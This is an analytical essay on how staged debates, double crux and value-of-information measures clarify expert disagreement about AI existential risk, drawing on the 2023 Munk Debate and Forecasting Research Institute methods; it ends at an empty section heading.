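# Adversarial collaboration, double crux and staged debate on AI risk

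## What a staged debate on AI risk tells an outsider

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether their field could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability of such an outcome. Kestin and Soares (2026), who later put nearly the same question to a public audience, report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The gap implies that a minority gave much higher estimates. Other experts consider the probability close to zero. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, found the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Most of the public has no way to check the arguments, which depend on how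 AI systems learn and on what systems more capable than people would do.

An outsider here is someone who must form a view on AI risk without the expertise to judge the technical arguments. Nearly all voters and most of the politicians they elect are outsiders. They often encounter the dispute as a staged debate, in which speakers argue publicly for and against a fixed motion and an audience vote or a judge's verdict usually decides the winner.

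In other formats, the disputants engage each other rather than an audience. In several of these, they look for a crux, a claim that would substantially change a person's view on the main question if they changed their mind about it. If someone thinks AI is safe only because engineers will test each system before they build a stronger one, then the claim that such testing works is a crux for that person. The claim that AI will take people's jobs probably isn't. In an adversarial collaboration, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, people who disagree jointly design a test or inquiry and publish the result. Forecasting projects collect people's probabilities for events, including conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another has or has not happened. Some recruit superforecasters, generalists with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments,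 who may not know much about AI.

We can compare these formats using four questions. The questions were written for this comparison and don't come from a published source, and a reader who mainly wants a debate to get the public interested would choose different ones.

1. Does the format show where the parties differ? "One side is worried and the other is not" is no help to someone trying to decide between them.
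2. Does it commit the parties to anything that others can check later?
3. Does it reward accuracy over persuasion?
4. Can an outsider use the result at reasonable cost, in hours and in background knowledge?

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The Munk Debates, a long-running series in Toronto, filled Roy Thomson Hall on June 22, 2023 for the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to the series' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Mila AI institute in Montreal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher at MIT, spoke for the motion. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies analogical reasoning, spoke against. Credentials would not have helped an outsider choose a side, because Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work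 on machine learning.

Von Wendt (2023) gives the fullest account of the evening in the post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. He calls himself heavily biased toward the concerned side. Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Von Wendt thought the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, was fair to both sides.

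Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end. According to a machine-made summary of the recording, Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Griffiths tried a show of hands, promised ticket buyers a ballot by email within 24 hours and declared a draw for now. Von Wendt counted the hands he could see behind the stage and got nearly a tie.

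The published counts differ. Von Wendt first reported 61% for and 39% against. A commenter under his post later quoted updated figures from the organizers' page, 64% and 36%. A blog post from the following week, Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, reported a 4% gain for the skeptics, which the commenter attributed to rounding. The organizers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives "Swing: -3% (Con team win)", which fits 64% to 36%, so those are the figures to use.

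Under the Munk rules, the side that gains votes wins. Bengio and Tegmark therefore lost, even though almost two thirds of the votes counted at the end were still for their side. Anyone who hears only that the skeptics won is likely to assume that most of the audience agreed with the skeptics.

### What a three-point swing can hide

Munk Debates (2023) announced a few days later that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes do not support this, because they show only a net swing of 3 points from yes to no. If the same people voted both times, the share who changed sides could be anywhere from 3% to 69%. The organizers' figure is the minimum, and it is correct only if nobody moved from no to yes. At the other extreme, all 33% who started on the no side moved to yes while 36% moved the other way. A yes-or-no ballot would also miss someone who voted yes both times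 but whose estimate of the danger fell from 90% to 55%.

The same people probably did not vote both times. The first vote took place in the hall, the second by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people replied. If half of the no voters and 44% of the yes voters answered the email, the result would be 64 to 36 even if nobody had changed their mind. Chance alone could also produce that result, because with 400 randomly drawn replies, the margin of error would be four or five points either way.

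A better-designed survey shows how much individual movement a net swing can hide. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience had its turn. This was not a staged debate, since nobody on stage argued the opposing case as their own. Soares also co-wrote the study of the event. But he and Kestin gave the audience identical surveys before and after, and matched the two sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

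Of those 89, 29 moved to a higher band of probability for an AI catastrophe, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 did not move. If the organizers had instead held a simple vote on whether the risk was at least 40%, they would have recorded 57% in favor before the debate and 65% after. That is a net change of about seven people, although 35 had changed their answer.

In the Harvard survey, 60% of the 15 people with little prior familiarity with the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are not much of a trend. Confidence rose most among the newcomers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, so the exact sizes of these shifts deserve little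 weight. Still, the people most like outsiders moved furthest toward the one invited speaker's view, and a survey taken that evening could not show whether they had become more accurate.

### What the format rewards

A team at the Munk Debate won by moving votes, and it would also have won with a bad argument that persuaded the audience. Debate can still help people find the truth, and in some controlled experiments it has helped judges who lacked the facts. But researchers could check those judges' answers against a known right answer, and no such answer was available for checking the Munk audience's votes.

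Von Wendt wanted his own side to explain the technical case better. He also suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage, so he suggested that the concerned side bring someone more extreme next time to do the same for Bengio. One commenter proposed cornering Mitchell with a question about global warming, while admitting it was a dirty move. These suggestions are sensible for anyone who wants to win the next debate, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

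The starting vote may matter as well. Another commenter guessed that people without a settled opinion drift toward fifty-fifty after listening to two equally clever-sounding teams, whatever the teams argue. Nobody tested this on the Munk audience. If the guess is right, the opening vote of 67% gave the skeptics an advantage, and an opening vote of 33% would have given Bengio and Tegmark the advantage instead.

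### What the speakers committed themselves to

A staged debate on AI risk tells an outsider very little that anyone could score. By von Wendt's account, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Mitchell declined to give a number. Von Wendt originally listed Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. A commenter writing as Bengio corrected him, saying that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. Von Wendt is a careful viewer who follows the subject closely, and if he misunderstood the range, a casual viewer is unlikely to do better.

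A forecast of extinction also has the problem that nobody would be alive to score it if it came true, so a useful commitment has to concern an earlier event. LeCun apparently made one. A commenter recalled him predicting that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would soon be obsolete. Almost three years later, Kestin and Soares were still describing the field's progress in terms of new generations of these models, which looks bad for the prediction. But "soon" doesn't specify a date, so LeCun could reply that not enough time has passed.

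The debaters' later statements don't show how the debate affected their views. Two days after the event, Bengio published *FAQ on catastrophic AI risks* (2023), a long set of answers to common objections, in which he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Presumably LeCun and Mitchell had not convinced him. The Hub (2023) ran interviews with all four speakers, but Griffiths had recorded them before the debate, so they can't show its effect either.

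### Where the four speakers actually differed

The motion was a poor guide to the disagreement. *Munk Debate on AI*, a 2025 post reviewing the recording, quotes Tegmark as saying his side was only arguing that the risk "is not zero percent". On that reading, LeCun should have voted yes, since the risk from asteroids is not zero either. Others in the hall may have taken "threat" to mean something closer to "likely", so two people who both put the risk at, say, 2% could have voted on opposite sides.

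The debaters differed on more than the motion, and some of the sharpest differences were between the two skeptics, LeCun and Mitchell. In von Wendt's notes, Bengio and Tegmark gave much the same answer on almost every point, but LeCun and Mitchell agreed less often. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, although important elements were still missing, and he expected engineers to keep it under control. Mitchell thought AI would stay below the human level for a long time. Asked about people using AI to do harm, LeCun said the good guys would have better AI, while Mitchell said AI would not make existing threats much worse.

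So a vote against the motion could rest on either Mitchell's belief or LeCun's, and both kinds of vote were counted together. The two beliefs call for different evidence. Faster progress than Mitchell expected would undercut only her case, and a series of failures to control advanced systems would undercut only LeCun's.

A patient viewer could find the point on which LeCun and Tegmark disagreed. According to Video Highlight's summary, LeCun compared AI to the turbojet and proposed building a system about as smart as a mouse, making sure it behaves, and then building a slightly smarter one. Tegmark had already objected to this idea in his opening statement, in response to a LeCun tweet about making AI safe through gradual refinement. He argued that this may work for weaker technologies, but not for something as powerful as a superhuman intelligence. This disagreement is a decent candidate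 for a crux, and each man argued his side of it in a timed speech of a few minutes.

The two sides also barely engaged with each other over Mitchell's argument that a machine smarter than people would understand what they really want, and so would not wreck the world by taking an instruction too literally. The usual answer is that a system could understand human wishes and not act on them. This answer rests on what AI safety researchers call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. According to von Wendt, nobody on stage used the term, and a commenter regretted that Bengio and Tegmark had missed the chance to raise it.

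The discussion under von Wendt's post got further with this than the debate had. One participant, who put the existential risk from AI at 0.01% at the very most, accepted the orthogonality thesis outright. Accepting it didn't change his estimate, because the thesis establishes that a dangerous AI is possible and he wanted a reason to think one likely. An outsider could learn from a few paragraphs of text that his disagreement didn't depend on orthogonality.

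Watching the debate takes less time and money than most ways of studying AI risk. It takes an evening at most, the recording has been free on YouTube, and reading the swing takes a second. Working out from the recording who believes what, and why, takes more work. Von Wendt did that with a good deal of background knowledge, and he needed Bengio to correct the result.

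## Double crux: finding the claim on which both sides would change their minds

LeCun and Tegmark disagreed at the Munk Debate about whether engineers can make AI safe by improving it one small step at a time. Neither man had any reason to tell the audience whether being wrong about that would change his position on the motion. Double crux is a technique for finding that out. Two people who disagree look for a claim that is a crux for both of them, meaning that settling it would bring one of them over to the other's side.

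Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a California nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and was teaching the technique by October 2015. Duncan Sabien, then a CFAR instructor, wrote the first full public explanation around the end of 2016. He warned that the technique was "less of a cake and more of a folk recipe" and admitted that CFAR didn't fully understand how people find their cruxes. He hoped it would help with unusually hard subjects, including existential risk.

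### How the technique works

Sabien's running example is a dispute about school uniforms. In CFAR's write-up the steps go roughly like this:

1. The two people pick a claim, A, that one accepts and the other rejects, such as "middle school students should wear uniforms". A difference in confidence will also do, if one thinks A is 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. They make A specific enough to argue about. Whether someone should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday is easier to settle than whether they should be more outgoing.
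3. Each lists their own cruxes for A, preferably before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. They want a claim, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. The supporter of uniforms might say that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The opponent might think this is nonsense but admit that, if it were true, schools should have uniforms.
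4. Each imagines having been wrong about B, and checks whether their opinion of A really moves. Someone may discover here that they had another reason all along.
5. If they can check B, they check it. If B is still too vague, they treat it as the new A and look for a C underneath it, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Sabien sums up the result in two statements, "if B then A" and "if not B then not A". For example, both people might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms blur class distinctions, and shouldn't if they don't. Each person needs to commit to only one of the two statements. The supporter of A has to give it up if B turns out false, and the opponent has to accept A if B turns out true. Whoever was wrong about B then changes their mind about A, which ends the disagreement.

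In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both people accept both statements, even if they never learn whether B is true. He reasons that they now agree on what the answer depends on. They began with opposing conclusions, and perhaps doubts about each other's intelligence, and now have a question about the effects of uniforms that an outside researcher could study.

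This is a fair description of progress when B is easier to check than A, but the two statements don't guarantee that it is. Anyone who accepts both must give A and B the same probability, because A is then true exactly when B is. If the supporter was 90% sure of A and the opponent 10% sure, they now disagree just as much about B. Two people could agree that AI will cause a catastrophe if and only if engineers fail to control it, and learn almost nothing. Sabien does ask for a B that is more concrete than A, and I suspect this requirement contributes more to progress than the two statements do.

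In an ordinary argument, people have a reason to hide their cruxes, since an opponent who knows them knows where to attack. Sabien describes someone burying the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points and hoping the other side wastes time on the rest. In double crux, both people say which points matter to them. This saves a lot of guessing, but a partner who still wants to win can take advantage of it.

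Sabien therefore asks people to assume good faith unless they have clear evidence against it. He compares this to guessing the colors of marbles drawn from a bag in which 70% are black. Someone who always guesses black will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses white on a random 30% of draws will be right only 58% of the time. The comparison assumes that wrongly trusting someone does about as much harm as wrongly distrusting them, which may be true between friends at a workshop but not between rivals debating on stage.

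### Aumann's agreement theorem

As part of the background, Sabien cites a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities for everything, called a common prior, and then update correctly on different private information. If their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then the two numbers must be equal, even if neither person has told the other what they saw.

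For example, suppose an urn of red and blue balls is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. Ann and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back. Ann draws red, so she gives a probability of 2/3 that the urn is mostly red. Ben draws blue and says 1/3. Once they hear each other's numbers, each can work out what the other drew. The two draws cancel out, and both people move to 1/2. If both had drawn red, both would have moved from 2/3 to 4/5, so they are doing more than averaging their probabilities.

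The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Ann's private information sorts these situations into groups. Her probability for the claim is common knowledge, so it must be the same in every group, say 70%, and therefore 70% overall. By the same argument, Ben's probability also equals the overall probability. With a common prior, there is only one overall probability, so Ben's is 70% too.

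People who disagree about AI don't meet these conditions. Before looking at any evidence about AI, one person may expect new technologies to be controllable, and another may expect anything smarter than people to be dangerous. Aumann's proof puts no limit on how far apart people with different priors can stay. Their probability estimates aren't common knowledge either. At the Munk Debate, Mitchell declined to give one, and an attentive viewer misunderstood Bengio's. A listener wouldn't learn much even from a clearly stated 10%, because many different bodies of evidence could lead someone to it, whereas Ben's 1/3 could only have come from a blue ball.

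Sabien acknowledges the gap and describes CFAR's attempt to extend such ideas to all kinds of disagreement as informal and preliminary. The theorem does not imply that double cruxes exist, although one user of the technique went further than Sabien and argued, with some hedging, that it does. If Ann and Ben had each drawn twenty balls, they would still agree after pooling what they knew, but usually no single draw would have been a crux for either of them.

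### Beliefs that rest on many weak reasons

The main published criticism of double crux is Lewis's (2017) *Contra double crux*, which argues that thoughtful people's beliefs about hard subjects usually depend on many considerations, none of them decisive. One of his examples is the existence of God. He expects that he would remain fairly skeptical even if someone convinced him that the argument from evil fails, and a believer who came to accept the argument might keep believing for other reasons.

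A single reason can matter little to a belief that rests on several. Suppose someone starts at even odds on a claim, and five independent, equally good reasons bring them to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Each reason must multiply the odds by about 1.55, because 1.55 to the fifth power is about 9. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

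If a critic completely refutes one of the five reasons, the odds fall to 5.8 to 1 and the probability from 90% to about 85%. Refuting a second reason lowers it to 79%, and a third to 71%. Someone who loses all five is back at 50% and still hasn't switched sides. To get the probability below 50% while leaving the other reasons intact, the critic would have to show that three of the five point the other way.

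A double crux should be even rarer than a single crux, because both people need the same one. A user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, roughly estimated how often this happens. If each person has a crux a third of the time, and the two chances are independent, both will have one about a ninth of the time. They will have the same one less often, perhaps 5% of the time. The user admitted that the chances surely aren't independent.

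Lewis also gives a case from AI safety in which the disputed claim was a crux for only one side. He had a bet with Carl Shulman, who had a higher opinion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work. Lewis expected that losing would substantially improve his own opinion of the institute. But he saw no reason why Shulman should lower his opinion as much if he lost, since it might rest on other evidence.

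Another problem is that a change in confidence may matter more than a change of sides. Someone whose estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 1% to 10% still thinks one is unlikely, but may now support very different policies. Sabien's instructions allow for differences in confidence, but Lewis complains that it is hard to say precisely what would separate someone who is "somewhat confident" from someone who is "almost certain".

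In the discussion under his post, Lewis proposed a test that readers can try on themselves. If giving up B would make a person give up A, that person can't consistently be more confident of A than of B. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a tax increase would be bad, and their crux is that it would cause a recession, but they are only 60% sure of that. By this test, they can be at most 60% sure that the increase would be bad. Having several independent cruxes lowers the limit further. Someone who has three, and is 80% sure of each, can be at most 51% sure of A.

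Lewis predicted that at least a quarter of the cruxes people name would fail this test, and offered to bet on it at five to one. A failure would suggest that the person had mistaken a strong reason for a crux. He also worried about people who pass, because if well-informed people weigh many considerations on a subject, someone whose view depends on a single shaky claim has probably given that claim too much weight. Two such people could settle the claim and agree with each other, but both end up further from the truth.

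His alternative is what he has seen good philosophers do. They compare probabilities, and each offers the considerations that move them most. They discuss these in order of how much each might still change someone's mind, and move on when the discussion stops being productive. A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism may recognize that their moral theories are a double crux for a dispute about euthanasia, but choose not to debate them because neither person will abandon their theory in an afternoon.

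### Replies to the objection

Defenders of double crux have pointed out that a crux can be a conjunction. If someone believes a historical claim because two historians vouched for it, and neither alone would have been convincing, then "both historians vouched for it" is a crux. The definition still holds in such cases, but the technique is harder to use. CFAR's write-up mentions people who have eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to sustain the belief. They would give it up if any four failed, and there are 70 different sets of four. Sabien advises saying so and carrying on, which seems reasonable, but the two sides no longer have a single claim to check.

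Eli Tyre, the CFAR instructor who had worked most on the technique that year, had a better answer. A person may have many reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of them would become irrelevant if that person turned out to be standing on the Moon. Tyre thinks many stubborn disagreements involve a background assumption like this, which neither person has noticed because both take their own version for granted.

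The calculation that gave a fall from 90% to 85% assumed that the five reasons were independent. If all five rest on one assumption, a person who learns that it is false drops from 90% to 50% at once. For some skeptics of AI risk, that assumption could be Mitchell's expectation that AI will stay below human level for a long time.

Tyre suggested watching for people who concede an argument without changing their conclusion. In an example he adapted from a real conversation, someone accepts all the evidence about the damage from global warming but still sees no point in cutting emissions, because they expect things to get so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) will help. The skeptic who accepted the orthogonality thesis in the discussion of the Munk Debate did something similar. Tyre also reported a real double crux about open borders, in which one person believed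 that opening them would hardly change the number of immigrants. The two people resolved it with available statistics and a rough estimate.

Sabien's less flattering explanation of why cruxes might be common is that most people, most of the time, do not weigh evidence carefully. If someone lists twenty reasons for a belief, one may matter and the other nineteen may be for show. He accepted that careful reasoners would then benefit less from double crux than other people. If he is right, double crux may work worst for the researchers whose disagreement an outsider most wants to understand, assuming they have weighed the evidence carefully.

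CFAR's staff disagreed about how many cruxes to expect. Sabien thought there was surprisingly often only one, while a colleague wrote that a typical belief has many. Lewis pointed out that the difference matters in practice, since someone who expects a single crux can stop looking after finding it.

Another defender accepted a looser version, in which a person with twelve reasons to order pizza can still say which one would shift the odds most if it turned out to be false. Lewis did not object to this, but thought the term "strong consideration" already described it well. Forecasters have since developed ways to measure how far such a consideration would shift someone's view.

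Lewis's remaining suspicion is that the benefits come from being curious and cooperative, which people can do without looking for cruxes. Sabien partly accepted this. In his experience, telling people to have good conversational habits doesn't work, but asking them to search for cruxes somehow leads them to adopt those habits. This claim is more modest than the claim that most disagreements contain a double crux, and an experiment could test it.

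### Evidence that it works

CFAR instructors told one user of the technique that they had always found a double crux when they looked for one, although it sometimes took more than five hours. This success rate is hard to interpret, because the instructors knew the technique well and often practiced it on each other, and because people who keep looking until they find something will usually succeed.

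Workshop participants did less well. A CFAR staff member posted figures for 124 of them in the discussion under Lewis's post. They had paired off, picked a disagreement and tried the technique for about 20 minutes, with staff available to help. Afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. Participants rated the value of the conversation 7.8 out of 10 on average, with an average of 8.1 among those who had found a double crux and 7.6 among the others.

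Ratings differed more by whether participants had easily found something interesting to disagree about (8.1 for those who had, 7.1 for those who hadn't). This weakens the case that the double crux itself makes the conversation valuable, although some who didn't find one said they almost had. Lewis remarked that alternative medicine also has plenty of satisfied customers, and these participants had paid to attend. Nobody measured whether their beliefs became more accurate.

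CFAR once made an informal comparison at a workshop. Half the participants learned double crux in the usual way, while Sabien talked to the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one looks like. He reported that the double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements, but gave no numbers. He also pointed out that his group had not been told to turn their disagreements into concrete predictions, which may explain the difference.

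The few reports of double crux on AI safety are not encouraging. A LessWrong user who had watched several hour-long sessions thought they looked like ordinary attempts to resolve a disagreement and made no more progress. A defender replied that an hour was far too short, because a deep disagreement might need more like 12 hours, and the participants might spend the first three explaining how they think about the problem. That may well be right, in which case we can't learn much about disputes like the one over AI from CFAR's 20-minute exercises.

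A proposal on LessWrong, *testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques*, describes an experiment that would test double crux. The researcher would recruit strangers online who had never heard of the technique and ask them to assign probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions with definite answers. Those who disagreed would talk in pairs for at least half an hour and then answer again, with payment based on accuracy. One group of pairs would get no advice, another would get general advice about cooperating and asking questions, and a third would take a short online course in double crux.

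Including a group given only general advice tests Lewis's suspicion directly. If those pairs did as well as the ones who had taken the course, the search for cruxes would have added nothing. The researcher would also measure accuracy separately from agreement. Someone who raised their probability for the right answer from 20% to 50% would have improved their odds fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, whether or not their partner had moved too. Two people who converged on the wrong answer would score well on agreement but badly on accuracy.

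Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment or from any other controlled test of double crux. Sabien acknowledges in the handbook that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

It is also unclear whether people can name their own cruxes correctly. Sabien assumes that they know the structure of their own beliefs far better than an opponent does. For language models, at least, introspection is a poor guide. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) had models forecast the winners of 59 college basketball games. A model first named the factual questions on which it expected its forecasts to differ. The researchers then compared repeated forecasts of the same game to find the questions on which the forecasts did differ.

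The two sets of questions overlapped less than they would have by chance. Before one game, a model named free-throw shooting as a possible deciding factor, but one of the points on which its forecasts differed was how often Iowa State had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier game. Missing information does not explain the mismatch, because the model had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts used. Repeated forecasts by one model are very different from a dispute between two people, but it would be worth checking whether people who say they would change their mind if a claim were false do so when it turns out to be false.

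### What reaches people outside the conversation

A double crux usually happens in private and leaves the two participants understanding each other better. Some of its defenders think privacy helps because the participants can concentrate on what would change their own minds, skip what they both already know, and stop worrying about how they look. An outsider might find a recording of one harder to follow than a debate.

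A few participants have written up what they learned. Constantin (2017), in *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"*, reported on a public double crux with John Salvatier about her post on the rationalist community, the circle of people around CFAR and LessWrong. She considers the technique "much better than a debate" because the two people find out exactly where they disagree before they argue about it. Lewis struggled to find a double crux in her report. Much of the conversation was about whether Salvatier's intellectual project was making progress, and Lewis doubted that settling this would have changed either person's view of the community. Readers can still learn from such a report where two people differ, even if the two found no double crux. Some people on opposite sides of the AI risk dispute have published dialogues with the same aim.

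Outsiders could also try the technique on each other. They may need someone to teach them, since according to *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* it had barely spread beyond people close to CFAR, who mostly learned it by word of mouth. They would also face a problem that a commenter under Sabien's chapter described after discussing a technical subject with several users of double crux. The commenter compared the experience to people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. They searched for a testable claim among their existing beliefs when they should have been reading about surgery. Similarly, two outsiders might discover that their disagreement about AI risk depends on whether companies can reliably test a system before releasing it, but neither would know how to find out.

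## Measuring how much a crux matters

If a belief rests on many reasons, as in Lewis's objection to double crux, refuting one of them won't change anyone's mind. A forecaster would still want to know which reason to check first. It helps to ask people how much they expect a question's answer to shift their probability, rather than whether it would change their mind.

Decision theorists worked out this idea, called value of information (VOI), in the 1960s. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has applied it to AI risk. Its researchers start with an "ultimate question", U, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. They then look for a crux, c, which is often whether a particular event will happen by 2030.

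A crux has high VOI for someone who thinks it has a real chance of happening and would change their forecast of U a lot if it did. A skeptic may sincerely say that an AI system taking over a small country would change their mind, but if they put the chance of that at one in a million, they expect to learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether it happens.

### Value of information

To calculate VOI, we need a measure of how far a forecast has moved. FRI uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is easiest to understand as a loss in a forecasting game. Suppose a forecaster's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, which is 0 for a probability of 100%, −1 for 50% and −2 for 25%. If new evidence justifies moving from 25% to 50%, a forecaster who moves will score −1 on average, while one who stays at 25% will average about −1.21. The KL divergence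 between the two forecasts is the difference, about 0.21 bits.

For a yes-or-no question, with p as the old probability and q as the new one, the formula is:

KL(q || p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The divergence is zero if the forecast hasn't moved. For small moves, doubling the move roughly quadruples the divergence. VOI is the average divergence over the two ways c could turn out, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is:

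VOI = P(c) · KL(P(U|c) || P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U|not c) || P(U))

Here P(U|c) is the conditional forecast of U if c happens. The most valuable thing anyone could learn about U is the answer to U itself, as if from an oracle. The VOI of that answer is the entropy of U, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is now:

H(U) = −P(U) · log P(U) − P(not U) · log P(not U)

Dividing VOI by this maximum gives a percentage, the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the crux would remove on average.

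In its summary of an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, FRI describes two illustrative participants, one from each camp, to show what a fairly good crux looks like. The last three rows of the table follow from the formulas.

| | Concerned participant | Skeptical participant |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
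| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0.042 bits | 0.0077 bits |
| Maximum VOI | 0.81 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Percentage of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the concerned participant, the crux is a piece of good news. If it arrives, their forecast falls from 25% to 6.2%, a divergence of 0.178 bits. If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%, a divergence of 0.008 bits. The participant gives the good news only a 20% chance, so the expected divergence is just 0.042 bits, about 5% of what an oracle could tell them.

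The skeptic's crux has a much lower VOI in bits but a higher percentage, because someone at 1% has little uncertainty left to resolve. The percentage lets us compare the two people fairly, but it can also make a small change look important. The skeptic's forecast, for example, never gets above 3.37%. A policymaker who cares about the size of the risk may prefer the figure in bits.

The four forecasts also have to be consistent. Today's probability must equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, so P(U|c) can't exceed P(U) divided by P(c). A skeptic who is at 1% and gives a crux a 20% chance can't go above 5% if it happens. Someone at 0.1% who says an event would bring them up to 25% must give that event at most a 0.4% chance. So a firm skeptic who says a certain warning sign would change their mind is also predicting that they almost certainly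 won't see it.

### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination (VOD) of a question is how much its answer should, on average, reduce the disagreement between two people. A question can matter a great deal to both people without helping to settle their dispute.

An appendix by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, another FRI report, explains how to calculate it. They measure the disagreement between two people, a and b, by how much each would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. They count both gains because nobody knows which person is right. In symbols:

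D = KL(P_a || P_b) + KL(P_b || P_a)

The calculation needs three values of D: one for the present forecasts of U, one for the forecasts if c happens and one for the forecasts if it doesn't. Then:

VOD = D now − [P(c) · D if c + P(not c) · D if not c]

Dividing VOD by the present disagreement gives the percentage of that disagreement the crux would remove. A negative VOD means the two people should expect to end up disagreeing more.

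Since a and b usually also disagree about c, the formula needs a compromise value for P(c). McCaslin and colleagues use the geometric mean of odds, which means multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root. If one person gives c an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) and the other gives it 2% (odds of 1 to 49), the product is 4/49 and the square root is 2/7, which is a probability of 22%. The ordinary average would be 41%.

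The two participants in the table show how much VOI and VOD can differ. Suppose that their cruxes were the same event. Both of them give it a 20% chance. If it happened, they would be at 6.2% and 3.37%, and the gap between them would shrink from 24 percentage points to less than 3. If it didn't, the gap would widen to 29.3 points. The expected gap is therefore still 24 points, although the event looks like an excellent double crux when only the first case is considered. By the formula with KL divergences, the expected disagreement grows by about 30%.

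When two people agree on how likely a crux is, resolving it can't shrink the expected gap between their forecasts and may widen it. Neither can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction, since they would already have moved it. A crux can bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is.

### An ideal double crux

Suppose two people agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 25% if c happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of c, which the first person puts at 80% and the second at 2%. The first person's forecast of a catastrophe is then 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 20%. The second person's forecast, calculated the same way, is about 0.6%.

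These two disagree about as much as many people in the dispute over AI risk do. If c happens, both move to 25%, the skeptic from 0.6% and the concerned person from 20%. If it doesn't, both drop to 0.1%. Their disagreement disappears either way, so the VOD is 100% of it.

This wouldn't be a double crux by CFAR's definition, because even if c happened, both people would still think a catastrophe unlikely. The question doesn't settle U either. Its VOI is only about 10% of the maximum for the concerned person and 48% for the skeptic, who would have much more to revise. Once c resolves, they will still be uncertain about the future, to the same degree.

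Until then, they have only moved their disagreement from U to c. That helps if c is an event in the next few years and U is one in 2100. The event to look for is therefore a near-term one that one side expects and the other nearly rules out. The two people here have a question that would significantly narrow the gap, but they still disagree about U because they also disagree about the question's answer. FRI overlooks this when it says in its summary that people who disagree a lot probably won't find a single such question, because if one existed, "they would already disagree less".

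In the ideal case, the VOD is 100% however we measure disagreement. In other cases it depends on the distance used, and FRI doesn't seem to have used the same one everywhere. Its summary of the adversarial collaboration reports that the best question for bringing the two camps together would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, which it calls 5.35% of their disagreement. Dividing the 1.22-point reduction by 22.7 gives 5.4%, so apart from rounding, the figure fits a distance in percentage points. The formula with KL divergences would generally give a different percentage. The summary doesn't define its distance, so it's safer not to compare the 5.35% with VOD figures from the other report.

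### Interviewing experts to find better questions

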